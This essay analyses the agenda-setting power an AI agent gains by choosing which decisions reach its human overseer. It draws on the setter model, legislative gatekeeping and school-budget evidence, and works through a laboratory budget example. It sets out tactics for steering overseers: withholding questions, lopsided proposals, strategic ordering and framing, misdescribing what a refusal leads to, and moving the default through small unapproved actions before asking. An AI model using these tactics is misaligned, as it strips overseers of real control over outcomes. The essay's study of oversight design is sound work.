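# Agenda-setting power when an AI decides which questions reach human overseers

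## What does it mean for an AI to set its overseers' agenda?

Agenda-setting power is the influence that comes from choosing which questions other people decide, in what order and in what terms. Political scientists have studied it in committees, legislatures and local government, where the person who drafts the proposals may have no more votes than anyone else. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a long series of their own actions, create a similar position because they do much of their work unwatched and put only some of their decisions to a person. Whoever or whatever picks those decisions has some control over the result, even if the person can refuse anything that reaches her. Benjamin Boudreaux calls this "agenda control" in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026).

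In a hypothetical case, a laboratory puts an AI in charge of its computing budget. Most allocations are routine and the AI makes them alone, but occasionally it must ask a person what share of the budget, from 0 to 100 percent, a particular project should get. She thinks the project should get 50 percent, while the AI would give it 80 percent if it were deciding alone.

The person is the *overseer*, a role that a panel can also hold, with authority to approve, reject or correct what the AI does. An *escalation* occurs when the AI refers a decision to her instead of making it itself. Their *ideal points* are the outcomes each likes best on the scale, 50 for her and 80 for the AI. Here, the outcome the AI "likes" best is the one it would choose if it could decide freely, and the word implies nothing about feelings.

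The overseer also holds a *formal veto*, a recognised right to reject any proposal that the AI puts to her. If she rejects one, the project might keep last month's share, or it might get nothing until a new proposal arrives. This outcome is the *reversion point*, or default, and it also applies if nobody proposes anything. The *agenda setter* is whoever chooses which proposals or questions go to those who decide, and in what order. Here it is the AI, but a laboratory manager could write the questions instead, and the AI would then merely carry out the answers.

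### Four powers

An AI in this position can hold four separate powers, and a designer can grant some of them without the others.

Gatekeeping is the power to keep others from deciding a matter. The AI could classify the project's share as routine and set it at 80 on its own authority. It could also never raise the question, which leaves last month's figure in place. Either way, the overseer has no proposal to veto.

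If the AI does escalate, it may also choose the proposal. It could ask her to approve 80, 70 or 50. When she can only say yes or no, she has to choose between that number and the reversion point. Political scientists analyse this situation with the setter model.

The order in which the AI asks questions is a third source of influence. Suppose the AI first asks her to approve a year's lease on processors that suit only this project, and raises the project's share a week later. By then, a share of 50 would leave paid-for machines idle, so a higher figure starts to look sensible. If the AI had raised the share first, she might have settled on 50 and then turned down the lease. Her values are the same in both cases, but signing the lease first changes what she is deciding when she sets the share.

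Finally, the AI may choose a question's *framing*, which is its wording, comparisons and emphasis. For example, "give the project 80 percent" and "leave all the other projects 20 percent between them" describe the same allocation. The AI may also choose which evidence to include, such as whether the request mentions the project's failed runs as well as its successful ones.

This last power works by influencing what the overseer believes. The other three can work even if her beliefs and wishes stay the same, because they affect which options she chooses between, or whether she chooses at all. The formal veto is an uneven check on them, since it lets her reject a bad proposal but gives her no control over a question that never reaches her.

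### Where the idea comes from

Most of this vocabulary comes from two lines of work in political science. The older one concerns gatekeeping. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's "Two Faces of Power" criticised the treatment of power in Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?*, published a year earlier (Stone, 2006). Their *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) made the more general argument that researchers on local politics had looked for power only where somebody made a decision. These researchers had therefore missed "nondecision-making", the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, its myths and its political institutions and procedures. Counting who won each vote does not reveal this practice, because the issues it excludes never come to a vote.

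Neither author had machines in mind, but their point about evidence seems to apply to AI too. A log of everything the laboratory's overseer approved and rejected covers only the questions that reached her. If the AI never brought up the project's share, the log would show nothing wrong.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the term "nondecision" conflates two things. Some nondecisions result from somebody's covert control, while others result from a general "mobilization of bias", the tendency of prevailing values and procedures to favour some issues over others without anyone directing it. In the laboratory, an AI that withholds the question about the project would be an example of the first kind, and an AI whose instructions happen to class all such shares as routine would be an example of the second. The overseer doesn't get the question in either case, but the second problem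 is easy to fix by rewriting the instructions, while the first may not be.

The other line of work comes from the political scientist William Riker, who invented the word *heresthetic*, from the Greek for choosing. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in *William Harrison Riker*, define it as manipulating the structure of issues for political advantage. Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, called it "the dynamic manipulation of the conditions of choice". He contrasted it with rhetoric, in which people win by persuading others. Tulis (1991), in *Comment*, quotes him as saying that in heresthetic, conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all". In the pure case, a person wins by restructuring the choice while everyone's preferences stay the same. Riker's own usage was somewhat looser, since an earlier definition that Tulis also quotes includes the structure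 of "tastes and alternatives", and tastes are preferences.

Riker's main example is the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and its long argument over how to choose a president. The opening plan gave the choice to the national legislature. The Convention adopted that method three times that summer, and it was still in the next-to-last draft. A group led by James Wilson and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, later joined by James Madison, wanted a president who owed nothing to the legislature, but it kept losing.

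Morris's group got its opening on 24 August, when John Rutledge, who supported the other side, moved that the two houses elect the president in a joint ballot. The motion passed by seven states to four, but it alarmed the small states. They had just won equal weight in the Senate, and the larger House would outvote the Senate in a joint ballot. Morris moved for a system of electors, and the vote was tied. The deadlocked Convention later sent the question to a committee on postponed matters. By Riker's count, at least seven of the committee's eleven members leaned toward the coalition of Morris's group and the small states.

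The committee proposed the electoral college, which offered something to nearly every group that might oppose election by the legislature. Electors would meet in their own states, so distant delegations would avoid the cost of the journey. State legislatures would decide how to choose them, which allowed popular election. Small states got a slight advantage in the number of electors, and the Senate would choose if no candidate had a majority. The full Convention gave that final choice to the House instead, with each state casting one vote, and approved the report nine to two.

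The delegates could reject or amend any plan at every stage. Even so, the plan that won did not exist when the summer began, and a committee wrote it after the delegates had rejected most of its rivals. Riker divides the alternatives into nested sets, from everything possible, to what was feasible, to what the delegates actually discussed or voted on. The Convention never discussed the system Americans use today, in which each state's voters choose its electors, though it was feasible. For the laboratory's overseer, every share from 0 to 100 is feasible, but she may consider only those the AI writes down.

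The example is limited as evidence. Riker credits Morris's side with persuasion as well as manoeuvre, so it is not a pure case of manoeuvre. He infers from Morris's conduct in debate that Morris was the author of the compromise, since no record of the committee's bargaining settles the question. He also grants that one anecdote cannot establish a general rule. He hoped for general rules because politics selects for people who want to win, and such people can be expected to behave alike. An AI that sorts questions for an overseer may have no such motive. The narrower observation that the structure of a choice can settle its outcome, even when the choosers keep every formal right, plausibly applies to software as well as conventions.

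### Why the question arises for AI

Human assistants have always decided what goes on the boss's desk, but with AI agents the number of actions grows far faster than anyone's capacity to review them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic systems as ones that adaptably pursue complex goals "with limited direct supervision". One benefit it lists is that a user can take many more actions through such a system than she could alone, though that depends on her not approving each action.

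Agents now run for much longer. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and workflows lasting several days with Anthropic's Claude Code. At an illustrative rate of one action a minute, a 25-hour run would contain 1,500 actions. An overseer who spent a minute on each would need the full 25 hours and lose much of the benefit of delegating the work, so something has to select which actions she reviews.

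A rule that people write beforehand can decide which questions reach human overseers. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose an architecture in which designers write a specification that limits what the agents may do and sets "human-in-the-loop checkpoints", where the system pauses for a person's permission, clarification or other input. Separate control software, the orchestrator, coordinates the tasks and keeps the application within those limits. The people who write the specification therefore do much of the gatekeeping.

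A rule probably cannot fully determine which questions reach overseers. Luo and Leon-Garcia argue for using agents because agents can handle situations nobody listed at design time. A list of checkpoints written at design time will miss some of those situations too, so somebody must judge whether a new situation falls under the list, and the agent is the one present to do it. Their paper counts requests for oversight among the intermediate steps of an agent's work, alongside tool use and delegation to other agents. It also allows agents to reshape the application while it runs, where the specification permits. If that permission extended to the checkpoints, agents could edit the overseers' agenda directly.

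Other designs openly let the system choose the timing. Shavit and colleagues count it as an advantage that a personal assistant could send its user clarifying questions "at strategically appropriate times". Such an assistant would choose both when to ask and how to word the question. Even under a strict rule, such as one requiring that every share above 60 percent go to the overseer, the AI may still choose the figure, attach the evidence and write the request.

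### Intent, aims and beliefs

An AI can do all of this without scheming. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Their example is about reliability, but it also shows a failure of gatekeeping, because the agent didn't ask about a purchase that any user would have wanted to see first. They point out that the company running the system could have required the agent to get explicit approval before acting.

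Agenda power does not always do harm. For Bachrach and Baratz, power requires a conflict of interests or values. In their example, an armed sentry orders an approaching man to halt, and he does. If the man is a soldier who accepts obedience to sentries as part of his own values, the gun made no difference, and they deny that the sentry exercised power. Similarly, if the AI's ideal point is 50 and it shares the overseer's view of the facts, the budget comes out the same whichever questions it asks or skips, and its control of the agenda only saves her time.

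Harm requires a gap, and the one between 80 and 50 could have two causes. The AI's aims may differ from hers, perhaps because its developers trained it to maximise completed runs and this project completes many. Or it may share her aims but hold different beliefs. It might overrate the project's chance of success, for instance, or misjudge which matters she would want to hear about. A gap does not guarantee harm, though. If the AI's forecast is right and hers is wrong, 80 serves her aims better than 50 does, although she still loses the decision itself.

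Bachrach and Baratz would not have called all of this power, because their definition also requires a threat of sanctions and a person who understands her alternatives. An AI that drops a question without telling the overseer threatens nobody, and the overseer does not know she had an alternative. This is closer to what they call manipulation, which they class as a form of force because it leaves its subject no choice. A looser definition of power suits the laboratory better, namely the capacity to move an outcome away from where the overseer would have put it.

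They also warn that a proposer's success does not prove its power, an idea they take from the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". A president could get every bill through Congress by sending only those that a majority will like. The laboratory's AI could likewise get every proposal approved by learning that the overseer likes 50 and always proposing 50. It could also get a perfect record by proposing 70 whenever the reversion point is so low that she prefers 70 to a refusal. An auditor would need to know her ideal point and the reversion point to tell these cases apart, and a log of approvals contains neither.

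## What can an AI gain when the overseer can only approve or reject?

When the laboratory's overseer can refuse the AI's figure but can't write in her own, the AI's request is a *take-it-or-leave-it proposal*, an arrangement called a closed rule in legislatures. How much the agenda setter gains depends heavily on how bad a refusal would be for the person who decides. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked this out for local budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, and political scientists now call their model the setter model.

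### The setter model

The setter in this model is a school board or public agency that drafts a budget, which residents approve or reject in a referendum. Nobody else can put a budget on the ballot. If the residents reject the proposal, spending goes to a level fixed by law, called the reversion point, such as zero or last year's amount. Each resident votes yes whenever the proposal is at least as good for them as the reversion point. The residents can't hold out for the budget that the median voter likes best, because the setter never has to offer it.

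Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants the largest budget it can get, an idea from the economist William Niskanen's theory of bureaucracy. This assumption doesn't require bad motives. They point out that a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more schooling would benefit the community and also enjoy running a large department.

They prove that a worse reversion point never shrinks the budget the setter can pass, and often enlarges it. If a budget would pass against a fairly good reversion, it would also pass against one that is worse for everyone, because each person who would have voted yes now has even more reason to.

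In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and three voters decide by majority. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get them to approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, all three voters would prefer a cheaper new bridge to the one they end up approving, but they can choose only between that one and the old one. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, once a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

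### The outcome for one overseer

The laboratory's AI, by contrast, prefers 80 percent to 100. Romer and Rosenthal briefly cover a setter of this kind, which behaves like a budget-maximiser until it reaches its own ideal point and then stops. Later models often assume such a setter from the outset. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022), for instance, gives both the proposer and the person with the veto an ideal point.

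Let m be the overseer's ideal point, S the AI's and q the reversion point, with m below S. Suppose also that her losses are symmetric, so that she dislikes a share ten points too high exactly as much as one ten points too low. She then approves a proposal x if it is no further from her ideal than the reversion is, or |x − m| ≤ |q − m|. The AI picks the share closest to S that passes this test. The result depends on where q lies:

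- If q is below m, she accepts anything between q and its mirror image on the other side of m, which is 2m − q. The AI proposes S if S falls in that range and 2m − q if it doesn't. The outcome is min(S, 2m − q).
- If q lies between m and S, she accepts nothing above q. The AI wants more than q and can't get it, so the outcome stays at q.
- If q is above S, both of them want a lower share. S is closer to her ideal than q is, so the AI proposes S and she approves it.

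Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, give the same expression, 2m − q, for a budget-maximising school board whose voters have symmetric preferences. This work is all about voters and public officials, so applying it to an AI and its overseer is an inference.

With m = 50 and S = 80, the formula gives these results:

| Reversion point | Shares she would approve | Outcome | Distance from her ideal if she refuses | Distance from her ideal if she approves |
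|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 to 90 | 80 | 40 | 30 |

The veto ensures that the overseer never ends up worse off than the reversion would leave her, but it doesn't guarantee her any share of the gains from an agreement. When the reversion is 30, both sides would benefit from moving to her ideal of 50. The AI instead proposes 70, which leaves her 20 points from her ideal, just as a refusal would, and moves the AI from 50 points away from its own ideal to 10. She gains something when the reversion is 0, but only because this AI wants no more than 80. A budget-maximising AI would propose 100, leaving her no better off than if she refused.

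The AI can therefore gain more under a rule that sounds safe, where the project gets nothing until the overseer approves a share. Under that rule the AI gets 80 percent. If she instead let the AI give the project 40 percent on its own authority and ask only for changes, the reversion would be 40 percent and the AI could get no more than 60. Romer and Rosenthal found the same effect in public finance, where most voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them. They also speculated that "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made agencies justify their spending from nothing every five years, might strengthen agencies whose work nobody was willing to lose.

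"Nothing happens" can still be a good default. If the AI asks to delete a dataset that the overseer wants to keep, she gets her ideal outcome by refusing, so the AI gains nothing from controlling the agenda. In the model, the best reversion for her is the one closest to her ideal point.

### What the formula takes for granted

Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Its predictions depend on assumptions about what the setter and the voters want, the rules of the process, whether voters look ahead, and what everybody knows. Several of these assumptions could easily fail in the laboratory.

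The AI has to know the overseer's ideal point. Suppose the reversion is 30 and the AI thinks she likes 55 best, when she likes 50 best. It will propose 80, she will refuse, and the project will stay at 30, which suits neither of them. An AI that knows its estimate might be wrong has a reason to propose less.

The figure 2m − q also assumes symmetric losses. If each point above 50 bothered her twice as much as each point below it, then with a reversion of 30 she would approve nothing above 60. A worse reversion would still let the AI gain more, but its gains would be smaller than under symmetric losses.

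A more serious problem arises if the AI describes the choice falsely. Suppose that a refusal would really leave the project at 45, but the overseer believes from the AI's request that it would leave the project at 30. She approves 70 and ends up 20 points from her ideal, when a refusal would have left her only 5 points away. Her veto no longer guarantees her an outcome at least as good as the reversion, because she can use it to protect herself only against outcomes that she recognises as worse.

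Finally, the model assumes that the reversion, meaning what happens after a refusal, is fixed and that the overseer can't amend the request. An AI that could change the reversion would have another source of power, and an overseer who could amend the request would change it to 50.

### Evidence from school budgets

Oregon offered a good test of the model because its school boards could not choose their own reversion points. State law let each district raise, without a vote, an amount based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6 percent a year. Decades later, that amount was enough to run the schools in some districts and almost nothing in others. If referenda delivered what the median voter wanted, these differences should not have affected spending.

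Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon school districts that set budgets for 1971–72, allowing for differences in income, local tax costs and the number of students per family. They estimated that a reversion, the budget a district falls back on if voters reject the board's proposal, was too low to keep the schools open if it was below about $211 per student. Boards with reversions just under that threshold proposed 14.3 percent more spending than boards just above it. Closure was a real threat, since some districts had closed their schools for several months after voters turned down a budget.

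Romer and colleagues report a similar figure, about 15 percent, from related Oregon research, but it adds little independent support because the researchers and methods overlap. They also report that districts that held no referendum spent over 99 percent of their reversion. This fits the case where q lies between m and S, so the setter can't get more and doesn't want to offer less.

The Oregon data don't support every part of the formula. When the reversion is below the voter's ideal, 2m − q implies that each extra dollar of reversion reduces what the setter can get. But above the threshold, Ladha and colleagues found a weak relationship in the opposite direction, with proposals about 2 percent higher when the reversion was 10 percent higher. They note that the theory doesn't predict a clear direction when turnout is uncertain. Their results are good evidence that a disastrous reversion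 helps the setter, but much weaker evidence for the formula's exact trade-off.

They also found that voters acted as if about 97 percent of the state grant money, which averaged $229 per student, didn't exist. The grants raised proposed spending by roughly 30 percent, with no cut in local taxes. They would have arrived even after a "no" vote, so overlooking them made the reversion look worse than it was. With the grants counted, nearly all the districts would have been above the closure threshold. The threat of closure probably worked in some places partly because voters underestimated what they had to fall back on, which makes it a real example of the problem of the falsely described choice.

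New York's rules gave school boards a weaker threat. Romer and colleagues examined 544 districts outside the state's cities in 1975–76, each of which had to hold at least one budget vote. If voters rejected the budget, the board could adopt a "contingency" budget that paid for salaries and other ordinary expenses, although it might have to cut activities such as interschool sports. The researchers couldn't observe what this budget would have been in districts that never adopted one, so they couldn't measure the effect of the reversion directly.

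They looked for signs of it in the votes instead. A board that wants the largest budget should ask for as much as a bare majority will accept, so its "yes" vote should be close to 50 percent. A board that proposes the median voter's ideal should usually win by a larger margin. The average "yes" vote on the first try was 63.9 percent in districts with fewer than 3,000 students and 49.9 percent in districts with more than 6,000, which suggests that boards in large districts asked for budgets closer to the most that voters would accept.

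But voters in large districts probably differ more from each other, which would also bring the vote closer to 50 percent. After comparing several statistical models, Romer and colleagues concluded that these differences were the main reason why district size mattered. Their better evidence for hard bargaining comes from second votes, where the average "yes" share was between 48 and 52 percent in small, medium and large districts alike. If a board had merely misjudged the median voter the first time, it should have corrected its proposal and won easily.

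At that time, voters rejected 142 of the 544 first proposals, about 26 percent. Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, reports that between 2015 and 2019 New York voters rejected only 0.7 to 2.4 percent of initial school budgets each year. Like the laboratory's log of approvals, these figures can't show whether school boards now ask for less or have become better at predicting what voters will accept.

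Oregon later changed its reversion rule, which allowed a more direct test. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars, even if voters refused a new levy. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared this period with the earlier one, when reversions were often zero or very low. As the model predicts, the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. Other things may have changed in Oregon over those years, but a before-and-after comparison avoids many of the differences between districts that complicate the earlier studies.

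The laboratory's equivalent of the safety net is a rule that the project keeps last month's share if the overseer refuses. This would protect her from a sudden threat, but it could also keep the share too high, because each approval becomes the next month's reversion. Suppose that last month's share was 30 and she approves 70. If she later decides that the project deserves only 40, she can't lower the share, because the AI prefers 70 to anything lower and has no reason to propose a cut. If the reversion had stayed at 30, her new ideal point would have limited the AI to 50 under the formula.

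### Do people accept lopsided proposals?

The model assumes that people approve any proposal at least as good as the reversion, even if the setter takes almost all of the gain. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested this in laboratory experiments with voting bodies. Niskanen's theory implies that a setter with a monopoly on proposals can impose its favourite among the alternatives that would beat the status quo. In the experiments, the setter could use its monopoly to bargain but not to impose its favourite, and the outcomes were less extreme than the theory predicts.

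*Formal versus Informal Legislative Bargaining* (de Groot Ruiz, Ramer and Schram, 2016) summarises experiments with similar results on a related game, in which the right to propose can pass from one member to another. The first proposer had an advantage, but a smaller one than theory predicts, and groups sometimes rejected the first proposal. The advantage grew when participants could communicate.

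These results suggest that the formula gives something closer to an upper limit than a forecast of what a setter gets from people. The laboratory's overseer might refuse 70 percent if she resents an AI that could have offered 50, even though refusing would leave her worse off. But she would first have to recognise that the request favours the AI. Members of a small committee may well know roughly what the setter wants, whereas an overseer reading a request for 70 percent may not know that the AI would have liked 80 or could have offered 50.

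### Asking again after a refusal

So far we have assumed that the AI proposes only once. In practice it can usually propose again after a rejection, as Oregon's school boards could. Of the 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues studied, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth.

Romer and Rosenthal had predicted that boards would start high, hoping that supporters would turn out in large numbers, and then lower their requests. Most boards made little or no cut after the first defeat. Of the 42 boards, 16 asked for exactly the same amount, 3 asked for slightly more, and 13 cut their request by 2 percent or less. Only 10 cut it by more than that. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that boards learned from the size of their defeat, though 42 districts are a weak test.

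Yet all 42 districts eventually passed a budget. One reason may be that more supporters turned out for later votes. In a Michigan district that the economist Daniel Rubinfeld surveyed, voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, and more women with school-age children voted the second time. Some Oregon voters may also have changed sides as closure came nearer, since "no" votes fell in some districts even as turnout rose.

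The turnout effect can't apply to a single overseer, but the effect of an approaching deadline can. If the AI repeats its request for 70 on the day before the project runs out of computing time, refusing may hurt her more than it would have a week earlier.

These accounts treat voters as myopic, meaning they judge each proposal alone. A sophisticated overseer would think about what the AI will offer next and might refuse an acceptable proposal to get a better one. Presidents do this openly. Ali and colleagues quote a veto message in which Barack Obama promised to sign the bill if Congress sent it back with his concerns addressed.

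Holding out depends on the proposer's uncertainty about what the overseer wants. Suppose that a refusal leaves the project with nothing, and that the AI doesn't know whether the overseer's ideal point is 30 or 50. If it knew, it could get 60 from an overseer who likes 30 and 80 from one who likes 50. So it might start by asking for 80 and come down to 60 if she refuses. But an overseer who likes 50 prefers 60 to 80. If she loses little by waiting, she refuses the first request, just as an overseer who likes 30 would, and the AI gets 60 instead of the 80 it could have got had it known her ideal point.

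Economists know this problem from the Coase conjecture, which concerns a monopolist selling a durable good. Customers who expect the price to fall will wait, so the seller competes with its own future offers and loses its power over the price. But budgets differ from prices, because a buyer always wants a lower price, while the overseer can find a share too low as well as too high.

Evdokimov shows that this difference can make a second attempt valuable to the setter. Suppose instead that the overseer's ideal point is either 20 or 50, with equal probability. After a refusal, the AI will offer 40, the most that an overseer who likes 20 would accept. For an overseer who likes 50, 40 and 60 are both ten points off, so she will accept 60 now instead of waiting for 40. The AI therefore asks for 60 first, then for 40 if she refuses, and gets 50 on average. With only one attempt, it would average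 40, whether it asked for 80 and succeeded half the time or asked for 40 and always succeeded. Evdokimov suggests on similar grounds that New York, which allows a second budget vote, could have higher average school budgets than New Jersey, which does not, though the paper doesn't test this prediction.

Even in the original case, where the overseer's ideal point is either 30 or 50, an AI that can keep proposing may have a way around the hold-out. Ali and colleagues call it leapfrogging. The AI first proposes a low number, just under 20. An overseer whose ideal point is 30 accepts, because the offer is close to her ideal and refusing would bring only proposals of 80, which she would reject. An overseer whose ideal point is 50 refuses, because she expects 80 next and finds it no worse than the low offer. The AI learns from her refusal that her ideal point is 50. It can then propose 80 every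 time, and she gains nothing by waiting because the AI has no reason to propose less.

If she turns out to like 30, this strategy gets the AI about 20 when it could have had 60. With these numbers, the strategy is worthwhile only if the AI thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that she likes 50. Ali and colleagues also show that the same bargaining situation can have more than one stable outcome, depending on what each side expects the other to do. Some of these outcomes favour the proposer, but in others the proposer can do worse than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

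The overseer's ability to hold out depends on conditions that an AI may not meet. If the AI has a long record of her decisions, it may be able to estimate her ideal point so closely that a refusal no longer makes it doubt what she would accept. Its developers could also program it never to lower a request after a refusal. Human proposers in these models can't bind themselves that way. If the overseer knew that the AI was bound, she would again face a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, however many times it asked.

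## What happens to decisions the AI never escalates?

The setter model covers only the requests that reach the overseer. Political scientists have studied proposals that never reach the decision-maker mainly in legislative committees. In the US Congress, a bill normally goes to a committee before the full chamber considers it, and a committee that dislikes the bill can keep it there, so the status quo survives without a vote.

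### When the overseer can amend

Suppose the laboratory's overseer can set any figure once the AI asks her about the project's share. Legislatures call this an open rule. She will choose 50 whatever the AI proposes, so the AI is choosing between 50 and the reversion point. Its ideal is 80, which is 30 points from 50, so it prefers any reversion point less than 30 points from 80. The AI therefore stays silent when the reversion point is between 50 and 100, and asks only when the reversion point is below 50.

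Committees face the same choice between releasing a question and holding it back. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) describe how a committee that releases a bill can get "rolled", an argument they credit to a 1983 paper by Denzau and Mackay. In their example, three legislators decide by majority, and one of them acts as the committee. She releases a bill that she and a second member prefer to the status quo. But the second and third members both prefer an amended version, which leaves her worse off than the status quo. Shepsle and Weingast conclude that a committee that can only move first "essentially possesses only blocking power".

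The table shows what the laboratory's project would get under four different procedures, with symmetric losses as before.

| Reversion point | She can only approve or reject | She can amend; the AI may stay silent | She can amend; the AI may veto the result | She can amend; the AI must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 90 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

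The bottom row shows that gatekeeping can hurt both sides. At a reversion of 90, the AI and the overseer would both prefer 80 to 90. But if the AI asks for 80, the overseer will change it to 50, so the AI doesn't ask and the share stays at 90. She would do better if she could credibly promise not to amend the request.

Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, reach a related conclusion about institutions in general. They find that gatekeeping is Pareto-inferior to an ordinary veto held by the same actor, meaning that the veto makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the laboratory, an AI with a veto over the final figure would reject anything more than 10 points from 80 when the reversion is 90, so the overseer would write in 70. She would gain 20 points compared with gatekeeping, and the AI would end up 10 points from its ideal either way.

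Crombez and colleagues' survey of governmental institutions also suggests that codified gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent. Legislatures tend to leave a way around the committee. In the House of Representatives, for example, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to remove a bill from a committee. Gatekeeping still happens in practice. *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping* (Thieme, 2021) found evidence of partisan gatekeeping in the Iowa House and the Wisconsin Assembly, although in other cases the data couldn't separate partisan from nonpartisan explanations.

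Committees keep much of their influence even though members can force a bill out with a discharge petition. Shepsle and Weingast point out that Congress rarely uses these petitions, and that the bills it does force out almost never become law. They explain that committees get a second chance to block a bill. When the House and Senate pass different versions, a conference of members from both chambers settles the differences, and nearly all the conferees in Shepsle and Weingast's 1981–83 data came from the committees responsible for the bill. A committee can therefore block a bill in conference after failing to block it earlier, and other members vote with that in mind.

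An AI might also have a second chance if it carries out the overseer's decisions. It could delay a change to 50, or make the change and later let the share drift upwards. Unlike the conferees, who are using a recognised right, the AI would be disobeying her, but it would weaken her power to amend in much the same way.

Gatekeeping gives the AI no extra advantage if the overseer can only approve or reject. By not escalating a decision, the AI can only keep the reversion in place, and it can get the same result by proposing something the overseer will reject. If the reversion is 60, for example, it can propose 80, she will refuse, and the share will stay at 60. Any other outcome requires a proposal anyway. Requiring the AI to escalate every share would therefore change nothing in the simple model, unless the rule also let her amend proposals.

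That conclusion depends on the overseer already knowing everything relevant. A request for 80 might remind her of a project she had forgotten, and she might then ask the laboratory's manager for a cut. The AI gains more by not asking when a question would prompt her to do something besides answer it.

### When silence means action

When a committee doesn't act on a bill, the law stays the same, but an AI agent that doesn't ask its overseers may act anyway. If nobody checks, the laboratory's AI can set the share at 80 whatever the reversion is. The table's columns that allow amendments then don't apply, because there is no proposal to amend.

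Presidents are a closer parallel than committees. *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action* (Foster 2019) credits the political scientist William Howell with a 2003 model in which the president moves first and others must respond. The president doesn't need to win a vote before acting, and anyone who objects has to undo what he has done.

How far the AI can go then depends on how hard it is for the overseer to undo its actions. Suppose she notices every change, but reversing one bothers her as much as a share ten points from her ideal. She will reverse a share of 65 but leave 60 alone, so the AI can take 60 without asking. If she can't reverse the change, or never learns of it, the AI can take 80. This extension to AI is an inference, but it assumes only the setter model and that reversing a change takes some trouble.

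### Moving the reversion before asking

An AI that can act without asking can change what happens if the overseer refuses a request. Suppose the project starts at 50 percent, the level the overseer wants. The AI gains nothing by asking for more, because she would refuse.

The laboratory lets the AI cancel processor reservations without approval as long as each one is small. Over two weeks, it cancels enough to reduce the project's share to 20 percent. Other customers take the processors, and the supplier has only one suitable contract left, which would raise the share to 80 percent. The AI asks the overseer whether to sign it. Refusing would leave the share 30 points below her ideal, while approving would put it 30 points above. Since approving is no worse for her, she says yes in the setter model.

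The AI has moved the share from 50 to 80, a change the overseer would have refused if the AI had asked for it directly. The formula 2m − q gives 80 because the reversion, q, is now 20 instead of 50.

The manoeuvre works only if she can't easily get back to 50. If the old reservations were still available, she could reject the contract and restore them. If restoring them were as bad for her as being 10 points away from 50, she would accept a share of up to 60. In general, the AI can push the share above her ideal by the number of points she would tolerate to avoid restoring the reservations, or by the number of points the AI has moved the reversion, whichever is smaller.

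The manoeuvre is also risky for the AI. If the overseer refuses out of resentment, as people sometimes did in the bargaining experiments, the share could stay at 20, which is 60 points from the AI's ideal. But the AI may not have planned any of this. The cancellations might have been made only to save money on idle processors, and the large contract might have been the only one left by chance. The overseer would still face the same choice between 20 and 80.

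Legislatures also inherit the results of earlier decisions. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) models a legislature in which each period's policy becomes the status quo for the next, and several players with vetoes must consent to any change. In the laboratory, however, nobody with a veto agreed to the fall from 50 to 20, because no single cancellation was large enough to require a question.

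### Why an AI would ask

So far the AI has asked only when a question helps it get closer to 80. An AI that shares the overseer's aims has a different reason to ask, since she may know something it doesn't. The best-known model of this is the Off-Switch Game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which covers a single decision in which a robot can act or let a person decide whether to switch it off. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) summarises the main result, which is that the robot permits intervention only if it is uncertain about its own utility function (what it should be trying to achieve) and treats the person's choice as evidence about that function.

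Suppose the laboratory's AI now has the overseer's preferences as its only objective, but is uncertain how she values the project. It estimates a 60 percent chance that a larger share would be worth +10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it would be worth −10. If it acts alone, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it escalates the decision, she approves the good change and refuses the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. It should escalate unless the interruption reduces that value by more than 4.

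If the AI were certain that the larger share was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking, and even the slightest inconvenience of interrupting her would lead it to act alone. This makes overconfidence a concern, because an AI with good intentions but too much faith in its own judgement skips the questions that would have corrected it.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati extend this idea to a long series of decisions. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. A control layer around it, which they treat as the AI player, chooses between "play", which carries out the proposal, and "ask", which defers to a human. At the same time, the human chooses between "trust" and "oversee". If the AI asks and she oversees, she can replace the action, leave it alone or shut the system down. Otherwise, the system carries out the proposal.

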